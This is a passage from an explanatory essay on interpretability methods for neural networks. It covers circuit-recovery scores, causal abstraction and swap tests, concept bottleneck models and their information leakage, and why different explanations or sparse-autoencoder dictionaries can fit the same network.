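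recovered = (score for "Mary" − score for "John", with only the circuit intact) / (the same difference in the whole network).

The circuit recovered 87%. This seems to be good evidence that the circuit does most of the work, but Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable versions of the test give very different numbers:

- Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole parts. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100%.
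- Activations copied from one other sentence gave lower scores than averages over many sentences.
- Replacing activations at every word, and not just at the words the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first, which is what Wang and colleagues had done.

A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by a wider margin than the whole network does. Something outside the circuit must normally reduce that margin, so the score is no better than 100%. The scores also varied a lot between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many of the individual sentences, and explaining a particular output requires a match on that sentence.

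Recovering the network's behaviour is only one of the three criteria Wang and colleagues used to judge a circuit. *Faithfulness* means that the circuit alone behaves like the whole network. *Completeness* means that the circuit and the network still behave alike after we remove the same parts from both. This sense of completeness is unrelated to predicting the output from concepts. *Minimality* means that every part of the circuit affects its behaviour, at least after we remove certain other parts.

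Suppose the toy network had two identical red units and output STOP if either was on. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful but not complete. With that unit removed, the circuit would always output GO, while the whole network would still output STOP for red signs because of the other unit. A circuit with both red units would be complete. It would also be minimal, because each unit matters once the other is removed. Testing each unit with the other removed avoids the mistake from the Senate example, where testing members one at a time made all of them look irrelevant. Adding the octagon unit would make the circuit no longer minimal, since removing that unit never matters. Without the minimality criterion, the whole network would count as an ideal circuit, just as the complete input counts as an ideal vocabulary if we look only at prediction.

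Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of sentences is defined only once one specifies how to remove the other parts of the network. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences removes only what varies between those sentences. The next word in all of them should be a name, so the information that a name comes next survives, and the circuit has to explain only why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also explain why GPT-2 predicts a name at all. The removal method also mattered in a tiny network whose workings they knew. Three automatic search methods appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly when they removed parts in the same way as was used to define that circuit.

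The choice between averages and zeros is a choice of contrast, so a researcher who has already stated what needs explaining has a reason to choose one. But stating that doesn't settle whether to average before or after calculating the percentage, and if the score depends heavily on such details, it is weak evidence for the circuit.

### Does causal abstraction explain anything?

Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is what we mean when we say that a network carries out a particular computation, not just a useful test for it. Their main example is a task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural way to do this is to judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgements.

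Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which a concept is spread across two units. One unit computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units are 0 if the inputs are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The concept "the first pair match" is therefore present when the two units are equal, and neither unit alone represents it. In a network trained on this task, researchers could not find the intermediate judgements by grouping units, but they could after rotating the activations. Geiger and colleagues' definition therefore allows the activations to be transformed in this way before they are grouped.

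The argument that this amounts to explanation relies on interventionism. If a simple model is a causal abstraction of a network, we can use it to work out what would happen if its variables had other values and how to bring those values about. We can then also say that part of the network represents something. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements for this: the part carries information about a property, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The octagon unit meets the first requirement but not the second. The red unit meets all three, since it would misrepresent the color of a green sign if somebody set it to 1.

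Some philosophers deny that computational explanations are causal, so they would reject the argument from the start. A more practical problem is that far too many models pass the test if we allow any translation, however contorted. Lorenz and Tull also note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) that researchers have proposed several related definitions of causal abstraction and disagree about when to use each.

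Geiger and colleagues accept that a correct claim about what a network computes may explain very little. They think we could hardly ask for more than causal abstraction if we wanted to understand only one fixed behaviour of one network at one time. But we usually also want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An explanation that held only for shapes and faces would be much less useful.

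This limit on the claim seems right. Causal abstraction shows that the variables in an explanation have the effects the explanation assigns to them, which no completeness score can show. But swaps between scarlet, crimson, cyan and green can't show whether "red" will still describe what the red unit does when the input is maroon.

### Does a passing score show that the remaining detail is irrelevant?

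A concept might pass these tests even though finer details also affect the output, in which case Woodward's conditional irrelevance fails. An IIA of 1.0 is some evidence that conditional irrelevance holds. In the original toy network, the output depends only on whether the source was red for all sixteen ways to choose a sign and a source for its signal. Copying scarlet's 0.9 instead of crimson's 0.7 doesn't change whether the network outputs STOP or GO.

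A model that uses the exact hue would also score 1.0, so surplus detail does not lower IIA. But if the coarse model passes too, we can leave the exact hue out.

A score slightly below 1.0 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose again that one red sign in a hundred is maroon and that the network outputs GO for maroon. If half of the signs are red, the copied signal comes from a maroon sign in 0.5% of swaps. The coarse model is wrong in those swaps and right in all the others, so the IIA is 0.995, even though the shade of red changes the output for every maroon sign. Researchers can find such exceptions by checking what the failed swaps have in common.

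Even a perfect score covers only the differences that occur among the test inputs. If another unit raised the threshold for STOP to 0.8 at dusk, every swap in daylight would still succeed, but at dusk replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would change the output.

The score also applies only to the output the researcher chose to compare, so the same swaps that support "red" as an explanation of STOP are evidence against it as an explanation of the confidence score.

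Finally, swaps copy only values that the network computes for real inputs, a limit that Geiger and colleagues also note in the simplest form of causal abstraction. Woodward's condition covers every state in which the network registers red, including a signal of 0.55, which none of the four colours produces. We could set the signal to 0.55 by hand, but that would test the network in an unnatural state. For explaining decisions about real signs, it seems reasonable to require conditional irrelevance only for the states that real signs produce, as long as the test includes signs seen at dusk.

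## Does forcing the decision through named concepts make them adequate?

The tests so far look for concepts in a finished network. The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose the vocabulary first, then build the network so that its decision has to pass through those concepts. Simpler versions date from 2009, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the current design.

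The model has two parts. A detector g turns the input x into one predicted value per concept, and a head f turns those values into the decision, so the output is f(g(x)). Almost any network can be converted by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. People have to label the training examples with concepts, but they don't have to label new inputs. There are three ways to train the two parts:

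- *Separately.* The detector learns to predict the concepts from the input. The head learns to predict the decision from the true concept labels.
- *In sequence.* The detector learns first, and the head then learns from the detector's predictions.
- *Jointly.* Both learn at once, by minimising the decision error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ approximates training in sequence.

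Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Average error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| trained in sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

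The bottleneck did not lower accuracy on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network.

### Correcting a concept

These models are attractive mainly because a user can correct them. If a radiologist realises that an apparent bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and the head will compute a new grade. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a cat for a T-Rex because it gives "two-legged" a value of 0.9. Setting that value to 0 changes the answer to "cat". Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models substantially more accurate than an ordinary network.

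A correction changes the model's predicted value for a concept, not the concept in the world. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

Since the head receives only the predicted values, the model's completeness is perfect by construction, at least when we measure it from those values and against the model's own outputs. The head is itself a decoder that recovers every output, and the input can affect the output only through those values. But each predicted value is the number a detector computes, which may differ from the true value of the concept it is named after.

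### When a value carries more than its concept

Suppose we build a bottleneck model for the four colours and allow it only the concept "scarlet". The head outputs STOP whenever the predicted value is above 0.25.

| Colour | True value of "scarlet" | Predicted value | Decision | Decision after a user enters the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 1 | 0.9 | STOP | STOP |
| crimson | 0 | 0.4 | STOP | GO |
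| cyan | 0 | 0.1 | GO | GO |
| green | 0 | 0.1 | GO | GO |

If we round the predicted values at 0.5, the model labels every colour correctly as scarlet or not, so its concept accuracy is 100%. Its decisions are also always right, although decisions based only on the concept's true value could be right at most 75% of the time. The predicted value carries 1 bit of information about the decision, compared with 0.31 bits for the true value, and the remaining 0.69 bits are leakage.

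In the last column, a user who confirms that crimson is not scarlet replaces 0.4 with 0, which makes the decision wrong even though the model had already classified crimson as "not scarlet". Conditional irrelevance fails here because values of 0.4 and 0.1 both count as "not scarlet" but lead to different decisions.

Training can produce such a model. Crimson looks more like scarlet than cyan does, so a detector may give it a higher value even if its training doesn't reward this, and a head trained afterward can use the difference. Joint training does reward it. Giving crimson 0.4 instead of 0.1 raises the average concept error by 0.10, on the logarithmic scale normally used in training, while the extra information can lower the average decision error by up to 0.48. The leak can therefore reduce the total training error unless λ is above about 4.7. Even a much larger λ may not prevent the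 leak, because a sufficiently sensitive head could distinguish 0.11 from 0.10, and that difference adds almost nothing to the concept error.

Havasi and colleagues describe the same thing in an animal classifier whose vocabulary contains "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, but if the detector scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, the head can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

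In the colour example, leakage is a sign that the vocabulary was incomplete. If we replace "scarlet" with "red", the true concept carries the full bit, leaving nothing about the decision to leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*) tested this by removing a large share of the concepts from five datasets. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

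Leakage can also occur with a complete vocabulary. The altered toy network outputs STOP for scarlet and green. It needs both "red" and "scarlet or cyan", but a head that computes a simple weighted sum can't combine them correctly. Distorting the predicted concept values can then reduce the training error. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the head was too simple for the task. They recommend first training several heads, including flexible ones, on the true concept values. If even the flexible heads predict poorly, the vocabulary is probably incomplete.

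### How researchers came to measure leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues noticed the problem within a year. Their paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), studied the same x-rays and birds, using maps of the pixels that most influenced each predicted concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises the parts of their finding that matter here, that a detector can be accurate without relying only on features of the concept itself. This differs from leakage. If every red sign in the data is octagonal, a detector for "red" might respond to shape. Its values would carry no extra information about those signs, but "red" would be the wrong name for what it detects.

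The bird labels make this kind of error hard to detect. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them. A detector could therefore score perfectly by first recognising the species and then reporting its usual attributes, in which case the explanation "it is a crow because it has black wings" would reverse the order of the computation.

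Also in 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that predicted probabilities can carry information about other concepts and about the task. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note that Mahinpei's team found some leakage even when the model passed on only yes-or-no values. In the toy network, this could happen if the detector wrongly classified crimson as scarlet. The value would then be "yes" for both reds, and the mistake would make the decision always right.

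Parisini and colleagues introduced two measures in 2025. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept ĉ carries about the decision y, compared with the true concept c, as a share of the uncertainty about the decision:

concept-task leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y),

with negative results counted as 0. For the model above, this is (1 − 0.31) / 1 = 0.69. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, compared with their true values. Suppose we add an accurate "red" to the vocabulary but leave the values for "scarlet" unchanged. The value for "scarlet" now reveals whether the colour is red, which the true concept does only in part, so there is interconcept leakage.

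Makonnen and colleagues measure the whole vocabulary with I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the predicted values add once we know all the true ones. With "scarlet" alone, this is again 0.69 bits. With "red" added, it falls to 0, because the true concepts already determine the decision. The value for "scarlet" is still misleading, so both kinds of measure are useful.

Measuring accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. On images of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were always right about both the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model was as accurate as a head trained on the true concepts, and the other was 67 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and the accuracy lost through this replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

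### Was there ever a bottleneck?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage results from how these models are trained. Training requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a single value could encode the complete input. In the toy network, values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for "scarlet" would identify all four colours.

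One study tested this by leaving some of the properties the task required out of the set of concepts. On one set of images, a concept bottleneck model named an object's shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts were correct about 24% of the time. So the concepts could account for only a small part of the first model's success. On another set, the predicted concept values also revealed some information about the objects' orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the task.

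Concept embedding models deliberately pass on more information. They compute two lists of numbers from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the predicted probability of the concept is p, the head receives

p × (the "present" list) + (1 − p) × (the "absent" list).

A correction sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. But both lists come from the input and can describe much more than the concept. With the vocabulary {scarlet}, the "absent" list for crimson could also record that the colour is red. The model would still output STOP after a user confirmed "not scarlet", so the correction would do no harm, but the concept wouldn't explain the decision.

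Parisini and colleagues point out that concept embedding models keep almost the same accuracy on the bird photographs with 90% of the concepts removed. Margeloiu and colleagues had expected that removing many concepts would make a bottleneck model much less accurate, since a single concept may predict little. Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

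### A benchmark with a known rule

In most datasets, nobody knows which concepts the right answer depends on. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by generating pictures of robots and labelling them with a known rule. The rule depends partly on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. One of their vocabularies instead lists six foot shapes, the only ones in the training data. In the test data, 40% of the robots have other foot shapes, so the vocabulary can't express whether their feet are pointy.

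They trained four kinds of model with this vocabulary. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy after correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

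The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and doesn't use its concepts until a user makes a correction. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the decision depends on the concepts, which has to be tested separately. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Correcting the concepts in the vocabulary could not supply the missing one, "pointy or flat". With every concept corrected, the plain bottleneck model was right for 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others. When the vocabulary included "pointy or flat", the figures were 91% and 93%.

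Skirzyński and colleagues also ran a version of the crimson test. They rounded a model's own predicted concepts to yes or no and entered those answers as if they were corrections. The plain bottleneck model's accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points with three vocabularies that relied on automated labelling, although no answer had changed. Entering the true values lowered it by 5 to 15 points. The head must have been using information in the exact values beyond yes or no.

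The same weakness appeared in real photographs. In a test on 25 bird species, correcting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% for a model with automatically labelled concepts, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human-labelled concepts. The bird figures come from one run. On skin lesions, averaged over several runs, corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with the clinicians' concepts and lowered it slightly with the automatic ones.

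Even with suitable concepts, corrections help only if they are accurate on the concepts the model gets wrong. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly. The expert's answers gave the plain bottleneck model 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, while the language model's answers gave it only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

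A bottleneck can work very well when the vocabulary is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, each recording whether a particular row, column or block was valid. Together, these concepts determine whether the board is valid. To reach 99% accuracy on the boards they decided, the models had to leave uncertain ones to a person. On clear images, the bottleneck model handled about 80% of the boards by itself, compared with under 3% for an ordinary network.

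### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is for the detector to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the head. If the designers also train the detector and head separately, training doesn't reward hiding extra information in the concepts. But the vocabulary then limits the model's accuracy, to 75% for {scarlet}. Havasi and colleagues identify a second problem. Most detectors predict each concept independently, so they may give both "fur" and "scales" a substantial probability, even though an animal is very unlikely to have both. They address this by predicting the concepts one after another, using earlier answers to help predict later ones.

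They also propose adding a side channel, a few unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. These can supply whatever the named concepts leave out, and designers can measure how much the prediction relies on them. When an application needs a full explanation, the model can ignore the actual values of the unnamed concepts and average over the values that usually accompany the named ones. However, the head may rely on the side channel and ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found that a model with a large side channel and ordinary joint training became almost unresponsive to corrections when its vocabulary was incomplete.

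Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to training. It grows as a predicted value moves away from a target that depends only on the true concept. In the toy network, crimson, cyan and green would all have the same target for "scarlet", so the model would pay for giving crimson a different value. They compared the task accuracy of several models:

| Model | Object shapes | Everyday images | Birds | Animals |
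|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| yes-or-no concepts, predicted one after another | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| weak penalty | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| strong penalty | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The accuracy lost by removing leakage depends mainly on how much the vocabulary leaves out. The drop is a few points for the birds and animals, but about 75 points for the object shapes. Almudévar and colleagues say this loss shouldn't be seen as bad, since it shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain decisions, but a model that names the wrong shape three times out of four is not much use.

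Both yes-or-no concepts and penalties made corrections more effective. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on everyday images, birds and animals, correcting several concepts could make an ordinary bottleneck model less accurate. Weak and medium penalties worked best when users corrected only some of the concepts, while a stronger penalty helped more when they corrected most of them. For the animals, where there was little leakage to begin with, corrections worked about equally well in all the models.

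A weak penalty therefore seems a good first choice when the vocabulary is nearly complete. When it isn't, a side channel at least shows where the unexplained information enters. None of these remedies corrects a concept that doesn't match its name, such as one labelled "red" that the network has learned as "scarlet".

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, so real vocabularies are usually incomplete. A model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate, and people seldom accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability. Useful models must therefore get some information from outside the vocabulary.

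He calls leakage benign if each predicted concept has a part that corrections change, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part, Rᵢ, that together meet two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input X that matters to the answer Y and that the true concepts C leave out.
- *Localisation:* I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given the rest of the bottleneck, the part that corrections change is as informative about the answer as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

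To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the decision error when every concept is set to its true value. This term directly promotes sufficiency. He expects localisation to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the provided concept values should be simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a separately trained model without them. The model with unnamed units detected the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. He also compared each model's five largest head weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two training runs of the model without unnamed units (4.45). Without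 the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01.

This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective. The robot benchmark also provides some evidence against it, since the concept embedding model leaked more than the plain bottleneck model but was more accurate both before and after corrections.

The argument from simplicity is less secure. If we give the {scarlet} model one unnamed unit that registers red, its decisions are right with or without corrections, so the extra training term can reach its minimum even if the head doesn't use "scarlet". Localisation then fails, because "scarlet" adds 0 bits once we know the unnamed value, although the true concept carries 0.31. Using only the unnamed unit is also simpler than combining it with "scarlet". In the bird task, the named concepts evidently remained useful, but that may not be true for every task.

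Leaked information may also be unreliable for new kinds of input. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the concept embedding model still encoded whether unfamiliar robot feet were pointy or flat. A probe trained on those robots recovered the foot shape almost perfectly, but probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate. The model's own head made little use of this information. The model was trained with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as approximating his extra term.

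The comparison of the largest weights is weak evidence that the two bird models decide in the same way. Five named concepts could have the largest weights while 500 smaller weights together determined the answer. The difference of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units often changed the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the vocabulary is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. The second claim confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a model passes on only yes-or-no concepts, those values fully determine its output, even when the output is wrong. With an incomplete vocabulary, they can't fully explain why the correct answer is correct. For someone who wants to know why the network decided as it did, the concepts give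 a more complete explanation in the model without leakage, although that model makes worse decisions.

So his argument gives designers a good reason to allow leakage when accuracy matters most, but it doesn't make the named concepts an adequate explanation. We can check whether they are enough for a particular decision by copying in the residual values from another input with the same true concepts and seeing whether the decision changes. In the {scarlet} model with the unnamed unit, crimson and cyan are both "not scarlet", but copying cyan's unnamed value into the run on crimson changes STOP to GO, so "not scarlet" can't be the whole explanation of the decision.

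## What if different vocabularies pass the same tests?

The altered toy network from earlier outputs STOP for scarlet and green, and GO for crimson and cyan. Suppose one researcher says it detects scarlet and green and outputs STOP if it finds either, while another says it detects crimson and cyan and outputs GO if it finds either. Both vocabularies predict the output for all four colours, so both have a completeness score of 1. Both can also pass a swap test. If the researchers assume that the whole inner layer carries their concepts, they will copy the whole layer from one colour's run into another's. The network then always gives the copied colour's output, as both explanations predict.

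But for maroon, which is none of the four colours, the first explanation implies GO and the second implies STOP, so at most one of them is right. If incompatible vocabularies can all pass the tests, passing doesn't show that the network uses any of them.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two inner layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to identify which gates the network uses and which units compute them.

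They searched in two directions:

- *From the network to the algorithm.* They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.
- *From the algorithm to the network.* They took two ways of computing XOR and looked for units that behaved as each one predicted when they swapped activations. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

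The numbers are so large partly because a unit computes a number while a gate takes only yes or no as input, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In the original toy network, the signal can mean "scarlet" (above 0.8), "red" (above 0.5) or "anything but green" (above 0.15). Only the 0.5 cut-off predicts that network's output, but with more units, several combinations of cut-offs can predict the output.

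Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit counts as new even if it only adds a unit that makes no difference. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But if a network has two identical units that register red, an explanation that names one doesn't contradict an explanation that names the other. The perfect scores for two different algorithms in one network are harder to dismiss.

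### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before swapping parts of them. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a way of describing the activations in new terms, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other kinds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

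1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Most networks that people want to explain nearly meet these conditions. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) almost certainly meet the second condition before training.

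The original toy network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose someone claims that it detects scarlet and crimson separately and outputs STOP if it finds either. Copying "scarlet" from a scarlet run into a green run should then give STOP. This swap produces the combination "scarlet present, everything else as for green", which no real colour produces. We are therefore free to choose a map that translates the combination into activations that give STOP, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The swaps succeed because we have built the algorithm's answers into the map. The second condition ensures that we never have to translate two real inputs in the same way, and the fifth ensures that the network already gives the right answer for real inputs.

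The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the network must supply the recipient's name. Their algorithm records the order of the names. With a small invertible neural network as the map, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. One model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

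A suitable map can exist even if no one can find it. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that began by copying the first object, every kind of map stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features from a network's activations, so they don't require a hypothesis about the algorithm. If the features were the network's own concepts, we might expect repeated training to find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, which sets an autoencoder's random starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds.

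The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. When they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some information. Other features mostly repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had, often divided more finely or combined in new ways.

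Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" feature. Training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary. It split the feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". On average, it captured only about 55% of the variation in the original features, so the splits are approximate.

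Dictionaries that reconstruct a network's activations almost equally well can still contain different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally almost as good, but in one test only 29% of the features closely matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary. With 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features matched.

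### What interventionism leaves open

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on which variables they can use. Explanations of neural networks need one too, because an unrestricted alignment map builds the answer into the variables, even if the concepts are as ordinary as "red".

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Many philosophers replied that the system must also have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if we may describe the system's parts however we like. Geiger and colleagues accept that interventionism alone can't rule out the strange maps, because those maps do let someone control the output. They still count such a match as a genuine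 case of the network carrying out the algorithm, but say it may explain little.

### Simple maps

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't store a separate answer for each combination. In the language-model experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Geiger and colleagues add that later parts of a network can probably read linear information easily, so the network is more likely to use a concept found this way.

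Some networks store information in ways that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat sequences, which record a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. We could allow more complex maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

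Researchers using linear maps can also find concepts that the network doesn't use. Suppose the original toy network has a rust unit that is 1 for rusty signs and −1 for clean ones, but the prediction head doesn't use it. Two green signs, one rusty and one clean, both have a signal of 0.1, so the network outputs GO for each. A researcher rotates the description by 45 degrees, putting one axis halfway between the rust unit and the signal. Copying the value on this axis from the rusty sign to the clean one adds 1 to both the clean sign's rust unit and its signal. The signal rises to 1.1 and the output changes to STOP, so it looks as if rust can make the network stop.

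In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in language models. They prove that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates groups of inputs and one that changes the output, provided that the groups are far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do this too. In one experiment, they used the subject's gender to control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, although English verbs don't agree with the subject's gender.

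The second experiment is more worrying because the explanation was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column. Researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B does something similar, but searches using rotations had not found the carried digit. A slightly more flexible linear map identified two directions that seemed to represent it, and swapping activations along one of them could change the tens digit as predicted. But removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using them, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

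### New inputs

Testing a map on new inputs can reveal that it has stored the answers, if those inputs differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that complex maps scored poorly on names that hadn't appeared in training. The same kind of map did very well on new sentences with familiar names, even for the random models.

This test also separates the two explanations of the altered toy network, because we can show that network maroon. The test is less useful when we have already tried every input. For example, an XOR network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so we have nothing substantially new to show it.

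New inputs don't expose the false effect of rust either. The rust unit responds to new signs as reliably as to old ones, so the swap will keep changing GO to STOP. The maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on examples they hadn't been trained on. A researcher can expose such a feature by changing each of the original directions separately, or by removing them and checking whether the network still does its task.

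### Repeated training

If we train the same kind of sparse autoencoder many times, we can keep the features that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, far more than Paulo and Belrose's figure might suggest, though the models and dictionary sizes differed. About half of the features reappeared almost every time, and about a tenth almost never did.

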